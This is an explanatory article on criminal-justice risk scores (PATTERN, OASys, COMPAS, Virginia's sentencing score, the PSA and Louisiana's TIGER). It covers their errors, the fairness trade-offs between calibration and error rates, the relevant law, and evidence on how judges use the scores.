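Congress ordered PATTERN's creation in the First Step Act of 2018. According to GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in good standing, or 15 days if they are at minimum or low risk and their risk has not risen over two assessments. They can use the credits to start supervised release earlier or to move to a halfway house or home confinement. Prisoners at medium or high risk need the warden's approval to use their credits, so the cutoff between low and medium risk matters far more than the other two cutoffs.

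The Act also requires the attorney general to review, validate and publish the system every year. In August 2020 the National Institute of Justice hired two new researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to do this, and gave them the original data and code. They soon found mistakes. The builders had meant to count the prison courses people completed but had counted the courses they joined. They had also counted each day of work in the prison factories as a separate work programme. They had used people's age on the day they left prison, while staff were scoring prisoners by their age at assessment. The sample still included people who had died during the follow-up, contrary to the published description. The published points also contained typing errors.

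After correcting the data and rerunning the same procedure, the reviewers got different weights for 37 of the 60 items. About 11% of men and 10% of women moved to another risk category. Among the men, 2,793 whom the old version had rated medium risk belonged below the cutoff between low and medium, and 2,337 whom it had rated low belonged above it. NPR's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022) reported that about 14,000 people were in the wrong category.

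Staff had also made errors. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) compared the risk levels staff had calculated by hand with those a computer calculated from the same prisoners' records, and more than 20% did not match. The prison bureau automated scoring in August 2021, and the corrected tool, version 1.3, came into use in spring 2022.

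None of this had shown up in the accuracy figures. The faulty version had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79 across its four scales, and version 1.3 had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79. Thousands of people can move across a cut-off without much effect on how well a tool ranks a whole prison population. The reviewers found the mistakes because they could read and rerun the code, and an outsider with only the published accuracy figures would have had no reason to look for them.

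The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) has the newest official results, covering 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019. In the table, anyone rated medium or high counts as flagged, and outcomes cover three years.

| Scale | Base rate | AUC | Positive predictive value | False positive rate | False negative rate |
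|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, any reoffending | 47% | 0.775 | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Men, violence | 19% | 0.770 | 32% | 38% | 22% |
| Women, any reoffending | 31% | 0.776 | 61% | 11% | 64% |
| Women, violence | 5.5% | 0.745 | 18% | 7% | 76% |

On the men's general scale, the share who reoffended rose with each risk category, from 10% at minimum risk to 31% at low, 59% at medium and 78% at high. Even so, 5,393 of the 16,866 men rated medium or high had no new arrest and did not return to federal prison. On the violence scale, two out of three flagged men had no arrest for violence. The general scales for men and women have almost identical AUCs, but the women's cut-offs flag far fewer people. As a result, the women's scale misses 64% of those who reoffend, compared with 30% for the men's.

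These AUCs also come from each person's last assessment before release. At the first assessment they were lower, between 0.717 and 0.748 for the same three-year outcomes. Most people's scores fall in prison, and on the men's general scale about a third of the average drop came from getting older. Men who moved down a risk category reoffended less (36%) than men who stayed put (47%) or moved up (65%). This doesn't show that the courses caused the difference, since people who sign up for courses and finish them may have been less likely to reoffend all along. Some prisoners never get the chance to take them, and when GAO looked at 16 prisoners' files, it found that 10 had spent more than two years on a waiting list for at least one programme.

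Every review that tested version 1.3 has found that reoffending rates differ between racial groups with the same score. In the 2019 data, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same general score, Hispanic men were 4.3 points less likely, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. The National Institute of Justice calls this "a form of racial bias". On the violence scale, however, Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for violence.

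For Black men on the general scale, the gap has grown. The reviewers found no significant gap among those released in 2014 and 2015, but a gap of about 2 points for 2016, 3 for 2017 and more than 6 for 2019. A tool can pass this test when it is new and fail it a few years later with the same weights, which is a good argument for testing every year.

In 2022 the Justice Department moved the cut-offs on the general scales. NPR's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released* (2022) reported the department's estimate that 36% more Black men and 26% more Hispanic men might qualify as minimum or low risk. The new cut-offs let more people earn the extra credits but do not change the scores, so a Black man and a white man with 45 points still have different chances of reoffending.

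*Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023), published in a peer-reviewed journal, also reports a test of PATTERN. The Justice Department's library describes it as the first external validation. It is external in that the people who built PATTERN did not do it, but Labrecque and Hester are the department's own reviewers, so a test by people with no contract with the department would still be useful.

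Some confusion remains about what the prison bureau runs, even after publication. According to the 2024 review, the bureau scores prisoners on a waiting list for high school equivalency classes as if they were already enrolled, but the reviewers did not test the item that way. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the Justice Department's 2025 inventory lists PATTERN as "agentic" AI (software that carries out tasks on its own), in use since July 2025. That label is hard to reconcile with a points table that dates from 2019.

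### The closed alternative in England and Wales

Prison and probation staff in England and Wales have used the Offender Assessment System, or OASys, since the early 2000s. They rate a person's circumstances, attitudes and record, and the system calculates the chances of general and violent reoffending. Staff use the results in reports for sentencing courts and in decisions in prison. In validation studies published by Ministry of Justice analysts, the scores had AUCs broadly similar to PATTERN's.

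Outsiders could not repeat the tests of OASys. Melissa Hamilton, a law professor, and Pamela Ugwudike, a criminologist, wrote in The Conversation in 2023 that independent researchers had no access to the data they would need. Since the start of the decade, the Ministry of Justice has let accredited researchers apply to study court, prison and probation records, with names removed, through a programme called Data First. To test OASys, they would need those records linked to each person's scores. To find mistakes like PATTERN's, they would also need the answers behind the scores and the code that combined them. PATTERN looks worse than OASys in the public record, but perhaps only because a second team was able to check it.

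### Arrests stand in for crimes

All these studies count arrests, charges or convictions, because nobody has a record of all crimes committed. If police missed offences at random, this would mainly add noise. But when the chance of being caught differs between groups, the validation has the same distortion as the score.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 people on probation, and 40 in each commit a new offence. Police patrol the first more heavily and arrest 20 of the 40 there, but only 10 of the 40 in the second. Heavier patrols have also given people in the first neighbourhood longer arrest records, so a tool that uses past arrests gives them higher scores. When researchers follow everyone up, the high scorers have twice as many new arrests, so the tool looks accurate and well calibrated. It does forecast arrests correctly, but it is wrong as a forecast of crime because both groups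 reoffend at the same rate, and more arrest data would not reveal the error.

Researchers cannot measure the size of this effect from real data, because they would need to know about crimes that nobody recorded. Many researchers think arrests for violence are less distorted than arrests for drugs or minor disorder, since victims report violence and police have less choice about whether to respond. If so, the violence scales are more trustworthy on this point, although their flags are also the most often wrong. PATTERN's errors for Black men change direction between the two scales, so the designers' choice of outcome can affect which group the tool appears to treat unfairly.

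Reoffending can instead be measured by convictions, which exclude some baseless arrests because each requires a guilty plea or a court's finding of guilt. But convictions miss more real offences than arrests do, and they depend on which cases prosecutors pursue and who accepts a plea bargain. In 2023 the prison bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a reconviction measure for PATTERN. GAO reported in January 2026 that it was too soon to say whether the researchers could collect and use the data.

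### Nobody sees what imprisoned people would have done

A judge deciding between probation and prison wants to know whether a defendant would reoffend on probation. Researchers can observe this only for defendants who got probation. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this *The Selective Labels Problem*. Past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data, and the people who made them knew things that the data leave out.

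Suppose 200 defendants have the same score. Judges send 100 of them to prison, often because of something the score doesn't include, such as a threatening letter to a witness. Of the 100 who go home, 20 reoffend. A researcher who looks only at those 100 would estimate the risk for that score at 20%. But if none of the imprisoned defendants would have reoffended after release, the true rate for the whole group is 20 out of 200, or 10%. If all of them would have, it is 120 out of 200, or 60%. The data are consistent with any rate from 10% to 60%. A larger sample wouldn't narrow it, because the width of the range depends only on the share of outcomes that are missing.

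Researchers can use differences between judges to estimate how often some of the people who were locked up would have reoffended if released. In some courts, cases go to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. If one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 60, the first judge's releases include people whom the second would have locked up. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 30 with the highest risk scores, and compare reoffending among the remaining 60 with reoffending among the strict judge's 60. They still can't tell whether the 10 people whom the lenient judge locked up would have reoffended, and those 10 may be the most dangerous.

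PATTERN is less exposed to this problem because most federal prisoners are eventually released and the reviewers can follow them. The samples do leave out people the government planned to deport and people another authority was waiting to take into custody. A more basic problem with using such a tool at sentencing is that its accuracy was measured on people who had served their time, who were older by then and may have been changed by prison. The figures don't measure how well it predicts what people would have done on probation.

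Using a score also makes it harder to test, because the score affects the outcomes researchers measure. A low rating can lead to a prisoner's earlier release, while a medium one can keep him in prison until he is older. Everyone in the published reviews left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020, and the reviewers calculated their scores later from old records. The next group, released in the year to September 2020, would be the first to include people who had a PATTERN score while in prison. The reviewers expect the pandemic and that summer's unrest to have changed both releases and arrests for this group. In January 2026 GAO still listed the August 2024 review as the latest, so there were no official results yet for anyone whose time in prison PATTERN could have affected.

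## Can a risk score treat every group equally?

PATTERN's errors differ by race, and so do COMPAS's. In 2016 ProPublica concluded from such errors that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant much the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Both sides had calculated their own measure correctly. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool almost never does well on both measures.

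### One set of records, two measures

ProPublica's journalists obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the Broward County sheriff through a public records request (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 2016). The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial, so the journalists kept only scores from that stage and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a score of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table covers the Black and white defendants among the 7,214 people in their final comparison.

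| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely to have had a low score. Northpointe emphasised the bottom row, where a flagged defendant of either race had roughly a 60% chance of a new arrest. Other researchers checked calibration and found that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates.

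*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in the journalists' data. They had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if those people had no new arrest. This raised the base rate of rearrest from about 36% to 45% and inflated the predictive values. The false positive and false negative rates hardly changed, because the first is calculated only among people with no new arrest and the second only among people with one. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction.

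### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict follows from simple arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that Np of them reoffend. The tool catches a share 1 − FNR of these, where FNR is the false negative rate, which makes Np(1 − FNR) correct flags. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

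FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people.

- With a base rate of 50%, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of all flags, so there are also 200 false flags. They fall on the 500 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%.
- With a base rate of 40%, 400 people reoffend and the tool flags 240 of them. There are 160 false flags among the 600 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is about 27%.

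If a tool has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate in two groups, a difference in their base rates of reoffending is enough to give them different false positive rates. In Broward County, if COMPAS had matched on those two measures for Black and white defendants, the lower base rate among white defendants would still have given them a false positive rate of 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for most of the gap ProPublica found.

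A designer can equalise the false positive rates by accepting more missed reoffenders or unequal predictive values. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the rate for Black defendants to match the rate for white defendants, while keeping the predictive values equal, would mean missing around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, compared with 28% under COMPAS. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

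The problem remains even without cut-offs. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) set three conditions for scores that state a probability. The score should be calibrated within each group. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who don't. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

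Suppose a calibrated risk score has the same average, x, for people who reoffend in two groups, and the same average, y, for people who don't. Calibration means that each group's average score equals its base rate p, the share of people who reoffend, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If the base rate is 50% in one group and 40% in the other, the first gives y = 1 − x and the second gives y = ⅔(1 − x). Both equations hold only when x is 1 and y is 0, which means the score predicts perfectly.

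The exceptions offer little practical help. No one predicts reoffending perfectly, and where base rates are equal, a score can meet the conditions by giving everybody the same number, which is useless to a judge. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to any method of assigning risk, including a judge's private estimate.

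According to *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017), designers can keep a risk score calibrated and equalise one kind of error between groups, but the result is no better than randomising some of an existing tool's predictions. The designer would make scores less accurate for some people in order to match another group's errors.

### Which kind of equality should come first?

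Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, want agencies to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one cut-off to everybody. The cut-off depends on how the harm of detention compares with the harm of the crime it prevents. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the cut-off is a 25% risk.

In the Broward data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent crime, so a common cut-off of 25% produces a higher false positive rate among Black defendants. To equalise the rates as efficiently as possible, a court would have to detain white defendants with a risk of at least 17% and Black defendants with a risk of at least 31%. (The paper reverses these figures, but lowering a group's false positive rate requires a higher cut-off, and the paper's subsequent argument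 depends on the order given here.) The court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk but release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Victims of violence usually know their attacker, so Corbett-Davies and Goel expect Black communities to bear most of the harm from the higher cut-off for Black defendants.

They also point out that a false positive rate can fall for bad reasons. In the ProPublica table, 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest were flagged. Suppose police arrested another 1,000 Black residents for minor drug offences, all of them low risk, and none of them reoffended. The rate would drop from 45% to 29%, even though nobody was treated better and 1,000 more people had an arrest record.

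Calibration has a similar weakness. A bank that wanted to refuse Black applicants could judge everyone by postcode alone and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white residents of the same area defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank would turn away creditworthy people in mostly Black areas. This is why Corbett-Davies and Goel don't consider calibration enough and ask for the most accurate estimate available.

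The case for equal error rates starts from the people harmed by mistakes. Chouldechova showed that, among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in punishment between two groups is the extra penalty for a flag multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, ProPublica's figures give a difference of 12 × 0.21, or about two and a half months more for Black defendants. After adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, she found that the odds of a flag were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants who did not reoffend as for white defendants who did not.

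A supporter of a single cut-off can answer that a judge doesn't know who will reoffend, and can only treat people alike when the evidence about them is the same. That is a good defence of the judge, but the two and a half months still fall on people who would have done no harm. The single cut-off also assumes that detaining any defendant does the same amount of harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different cut-offs might be justified if detaining Black defendants did more social damage. In the much-revised 2023 version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues go further and advise designers to compare the likely consequences of different policies instead of satisfying any formal definition of fairness.

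A judge comparing two defendants needs at least calibration, because without it the same score means different levels of risk for different groups. Error rates are more useful for finding out whom the mistakes harm. The disparity in punishment can also be reduced without changing the score. Under Chouldechova's formula, it would halve if a flag added six months to a sentence instead of 12.

Sandra Mayson, a law professor and former public defender, also wants to change how courts use a score. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), she argues that any prediction projects the past forward, so an unequal past produces unequal predictions. Forcing the predictions to be equal can make them useless. She cites a study in which the criminologist Richard Berk adjusted data on young offenders so that a tool predicted violence equally often for Black and white juveniles. The tool then missed 98% of violent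 rearrests among Black juveniles and 92% among white juveniles. Abandoning algorithms wouldn't solve the problem either, because judges also rely on the past, only less visibly. Mayson wants courts to respond to high risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible.

This would make a false positive much less harmful, and perhaps even helpful. But support costs money, and judges will imprison some people for their crimes whatever help is available. For those people, someone still has to decide how to divide the errors.

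### When the base rate is itself distorted

These base rates measure arrests, not crimes. If unequal policing explained the whole difference in arrest rates between two groups, as in the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, their base rates for crime would be equal. The impossibility result would then not apply to a score that predicted crime.

Mayson gives marijuana as an example of such distortion. Black and white Americans use it at about the same rate, but police arrest Black people for it much more often. In 2017 the Black arrest rate was at least twice the white rate for nearly every kind of crime, and about seven times as high for murder and robbery. Unequal policing and real differences in offending could both contribute to these gaps, and Mayson warns against assuming that either one explains them all.

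This distinction affects the remedy. If the records are distorted, a designer could in theory adjust them, but would need to know how distorted they are. Mayson would predict serious crime instead of "any arrest". Where even those records are unreliable, she thinks courts should not use the prediction to justify coercion. Corbett-Davies and Goel also prefer to predict arrests for violence. But police made arrests in only about 46% of the violent crimes known to them in 2017, so those records are far from complete.

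Distortion can also affect the facts that go into a score. When Mayson worked in New Orleans, police arrested Black men so often for trivial things that three past arrests revealed little about a Black man, while three arrests were unusual for a white man and a warning sign. A tool that ignores race gives both men the same points, so it overstates the Black man's risk relative to the white man's. If it took race into account, it could correct this and predict better.

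Ignoring sex causes a similar error. In Broward County, fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with that score. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county didn't use it.

### What the law allows

The US Constitution guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws, and courts scrutinize unequal treatment more strictly when it is based on some characteristics than on others. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares these levels of scrutiny with computer scientists' definitions of fairness.

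| Characteristic | What a government must show to treat people differently |
|---|---|
| Race | It has a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Sex | The difference in treatment is substantially related to an important interest |
| Age | The difference in treatment is rationally connected to a legitimate interest |

Nguyen and colleagues found a consensus against using race as an input, but disagreement about sex and age. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected to the use of sex in the COMPAS score at his sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that including sex made the score more accurate, which benefited defendants too. The court did not rule on equal protection, because Loomis had argued only that the use of sex violated his right to due process. New Jersey, by contrast, forbids pretrial release recommendations that discriminate by gender.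 Nguyen and colleagues read this as a ban on using sex as an input, but the wording seems to leave room to argue that omitting sex is discriminatory if it makes the score overstate women's risk.

The law makes it hard to equalise error rates across races directly. Doing so usually requires a separate cut-off for each race, an explicit racial classification that courts review under their strictest standard. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *SFFA v. Harvard*, which stopped colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, makes courts less likely to approve such cut-offs, although the case did not involve sentencing. The correction that Mayson's New Orleans example calls for would face the same difficulty.

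A designer can still take account of race while building a tool. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that a race-conscious effort to reduce bias needs special justification only if it is a racial classification, and that not every such effort is one. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, for example, found that past arrests predicted differently for different races, so it used past convictions for everyone instead. This made the tool somewhat less accurate, but the tool scores people of every race by the same rule, which should be much easier to defend in court than separate cut-offs.

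Defendants also have little constitutional protection against a tool that ignores race but has different error rates for different races. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a disproportionate effect on one race is relevant but not enough alone to prove unconstitutional discrimination, so a defendant who had only ProPublica's error rates would probably lose. Legislatures can require more than the Constitution does. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial tools to have equal error rates across groups, but it didn't pass. California requires information on how accurate its pretrial tools are for each race and gender, but doesn't require the figures to match.

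Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding three things separately for each characteristic: whether to exclude it from the inputs, whether to require equal results across groups, and whether to ignore it when judging if two people are alike. They suggest that each step needs more scrutiny than the one before, but they haven't yet tested whether the public or court officials agree with that order.

The last of the three is *individual fairness*, the idea that similar people should get similar scores. Nguyen and colleagues found support for it in Supreme Court decisions but not in the statutes and regulations on risk tools. It is also difficult to apply, because an auditor cannot measure it until someone has decided what makes people similar. The two men in New Orleans with three arrests each should get the same score if race is irrelevant to whether they are alike, but not if the way police treated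 them counts.

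## Do judges decide better when they are given a score?

A risk score can predict well, and be fair by whichever definition a court prefers, without improving sentencing. The judge may ignore it, follow it only for some defendants, or use it to justify a decision she already wanted to make. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, cite a simulation in which letting an algorithm decide whom to jail before trial reduced crime by up to 24% without increasing the number of people in jail. But the simulation didn't include judges, who almost always make the final decision in real courts.

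Even a judge who trusts the score may not know what to do with it. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a risk score predicts what a person will do if the court does nothing, while the judge needs to know what difference her decision would make. For example, two men might have the same score because each has a 40% chance of a new arrest if he goes home without paying bail. Cash bail might cut one man's chance to 15% but raise the other's to 50%, because he spends a week in jail looking for the money and loses his job.

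### Felony sentences in Virginia

Virginia offers the best evidence on sentencing, partly because its sentencing commission keeps detailed records. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. The commission built a points score to predict whether an offender will be convicted of a new felony within three years, and courts across the state began using it in July 2002. The score applies to people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud whose sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up the points. If the total is below the cut-off, they tick a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet, but the judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

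Stevenson and Doleac first compared people just above and just below the cut-off. These people are nearly identical apart from the recommendation, so a jump in sentences at that point most likely comes from it. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to their published article gives the difference as 1.75 months, where the average sentence was 10.7 months. So judges, or prosecutors bargaining with defendants in anticipation of what judges would do, did pay attention to the recommendation, but judges followed it for only 44% of the people who got one.

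To find the overall effect, the researchers took people who were eligible for a score and measured how their outcomes changed after 2002. They then subtracted the change over the same period for people who were not eligible, such as those convicted of burglary. This removes anything that affected everybody, such as a general rise in sentences. The appendix gives these results for 64,675 cases from fiscal years 2001 to 2004:

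| Outcome | Estimated effect of adopting the score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +1.0 percentage point | ±1.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | ±4.5 |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 percentage points | ±1.1 |

None of the three estimates is distinguishable from zero. Virginia wanted fewer people incarcerated, and that didn't happen. Reoffending didn't fall either, as it should have if judges had imprisoned high-risk people in place of low-risk ones. Among the several other measures of reoffending in the appendix, the only clear change was a rise of 1.6 percentage points, from about 15%, in new felony convictions in the three years after release. With that many measures, one may change by chance.

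The working paper estimates that sentences rose by about 10% for the riskiest fifth of defendants and fell by about 7% for the least risky fifth. The state had intended the tick only as a reason for leniency, but judges also seem to have sentenced defendants more harshly for not having one.

Age explains much of the disappointing result. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the Virginia score, more than the nine points for having been locked up five or more times as an adult, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Among people with the same score, the same guideline recommendation and the same judge, those under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac don't think this shows bad prediction, because a judge can know that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think him less to blame than a man of 40. If they are right, earlier simulations counted mercy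 as error and overstated the gains from using an algorithm.

Judges used their discretion less leniently with Black defendants, whose sentences were about 12% longer in the same comparison. Adopting the score had no detectable effect on racial disparities statewide, though the working paper's estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. In the half of courts where judges responded most to the cut-off, it finds a relative increase of about 17%. The paper calls this a red flag but is cautious about generalizing from it, since those judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

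In one of the appendix's simulations, judges always follow the score, and everyone below the cut-off avoids jail and prison. The share of eligible people behind bars falls by about 19 percentage points, far more than Virginia achieved. The gap between defendants under 23 and older ones widens by 12 points, compared with about 4 in reality, and Black defendants' sentences rise by about 18% relative to white defendants'. In a milder version, people facing prison get a year in jail instead of going free. Incarceration then falls by only 7 points, and the racial effect is no longer detectable. According to the summary of the article published in 2024, strict adherence would have meant less incarceration but longer sentences for the young. Whether the judges did harm by departing from the score therefore depends on how much leniency the young deserve, which no follow-up study can determine.

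Judges also lost interest in the score, sparing 45 to 50% of low-risk defendants in the early years but only 35 to 40% by 2017. In a survey cited in the working paper, about half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score. One judge explained why he didn't use it by saying, "I also don't go to psychics." Ignoring the score may not have deprived him of much information, since its AUC was only 0.58 among the fairly similar people it covered.

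### Bail, and a score as cover

Virginia has a separate score for sex offenders. A high score raises the upper end of the recommended sentence, and no score leads to a recommendation of leniency. Yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after courts adopted it, according to the working paper. Several judges told the researchers that a low score protects them because, if they are lenient and the person commits another crime, they can point to a second opinion.

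Albright (2024) found a similar pattern in bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright attributes this at least partly to the protection a recommendation gives a judge's reputation if a lenient decision turns out badly. A recommendation can therefore change a judge's decision even when it contains no new information about the defendant.

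Bail decisions should suit an algorithm better than sentencing does. The court has not convicted the defendant, so blame shouldn't affect the decision, and the judge mainly has to predict whether he will return to court and stay out of trouble for a few months. Kentucky tried to make judges use a score for this. A 2011 law required them to consider it and made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk, although a judge could overrule the default by giving a reason.

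Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed the kind of bail they set after the tool's adoption, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and within a few years judges had drifted back towards their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests before trial also increased. Racial disparities grew too, which Stevenson and Doleac attribute largely to judges in some regions using the tool more than judges elsewhere. If the judges who respond most to the tool work where most defendants are white, a state's racial gap can widen even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently.

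### Two trials that showed the score to some judges

A randomized trial avoids the problem that other things change along with the law. Researchers have run several with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail score that dozens of American jurisdictions use. Its nine inputs are the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and adds a flag for the risk of violence. A local formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation on whether to ask for cash bail.

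In Dane County, Wisconsin, a random draw decided whether the judge saw the PSA in each case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed interim data on 1,891 cases. The Utah trial that Imai and colleagues describe covered 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. These figures come from the two papers' tables:

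| | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge released without cash bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

Seeing the PSA moved judges about 6 percentage points towards its recommendation in both Dane County, Wisconsin, and Utah. The Wisconsin judge was more lenient than the formula and the Utah judges were far harsher, so following it every time would have increased the use of cash bail in Dane County and cut it by more than half in Utah. Whether an instrument is lenient or harsh therefore depends on how the local judges decide without it.

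It is harder to measure whether the decisions got better, because nobody sees what people who had to post bail would have done without it. Randomization partly solves this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and judges release 700 of them without cash bail. Without the score, 140 of the 700 commit a new crime and 560 don't. With the score, 120 do and 580 don't. In each group, an unknown number of people, N, would commit no new crime if released without cash bail. Because the groups were formed at random, N should be about the same in both. Judges wrongly demand bail from N − 560 people without the score and N − 580 with it, which is 20 fewer. They also wrongly release 20 fewer people. That makes 40 fewer mistakes per 1,000 defendants, whatever N is.

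Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this logic in Dane County and found that showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. Automatically following the recommendation would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide, because more people who would have stayed out of trouble would have had to post cash bail. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have been worse. The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest improvement in the judge's decisions. Even the 5.6-point rise in agreement has a margin of error of about 4 points.

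In a rough comparison from the Utah tables, averaged over all the cases, about 16% of defendants whose judge did not see the PSA had a new arrest within two years, against about 17% of those whose judge did. Chance could easily produce that gap. When judges saw the PSA, about 5 more defendants in every 100 went without cash bail. Someone who thinks unnecessary bail does serious harm could count that as a gain. Imai and colleagues argue that such a verdict depends on how much weight people give to each kind of outcome.

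*Ghosting the Machine*, a 2023 study of judges' resistance to a reoffending score, argues against these tools on the grounds that they are expensive to run and have shown no benefit in practice. The Wisconsin and Virginia results fit that view, while Utah's are a partial exception. Both trials concern bail, and the sizes of their effects don't carry over to sentencing, where judges also punish and can imprison people for years. The way judges respond does seem to carry over. At both stages they move a little towards the recommendation, keep most of their old habits and depart from the recommendation only for particular kinds of defendant.

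### Louisiana's rule for parole

One alternative is to remove human discretion. ProPublica and Verite News reported in April 2025 that Louisiana had become the only state to use a risk score to bar prisoners from parole automatically. Under a law passed in 2024, only people rated low risk can have a parole hearing. The same package of laws abolished parole for nearly everyone whose crime came after 1 August 2024, so the risk-score rule applies to people who were already in prison.

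The score is called TIGER, for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built it with a $1.75 million federal grant to decide which prisoners most needed counselling, drug treatment and job training. Its inputs include a prisoner's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and past parole violations. Most are fixed by the time he enters prison, and none reflects what he does there. Louisiana prisoners can't lower their TIGER scores by finishing courses, the way federal prisoners can lower their PATTERN scores.

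The parole board began considering the score in 2018 as one factor among many. LSU described one early beneficiary, Theortric Givens, who left Angola prison after 44 years in part because of his low rating. People with a moderate rating could also be released. Alonzo Allen, who had drug and gun convictions and two parole revocations, had a moderate rating when he went before the board in 2021. A board member asked whether the score might be wrong, the warden praised Allen's work in prison, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was driving a truck and had not violated his parole.

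Calvin Alexander had the same rating and a similar record. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing in September 2024, officials wrote to say he was no longer eligible. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had a moderate or high rating, though some would not have qualified for parole anyway. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score between August and mid-December 2024.

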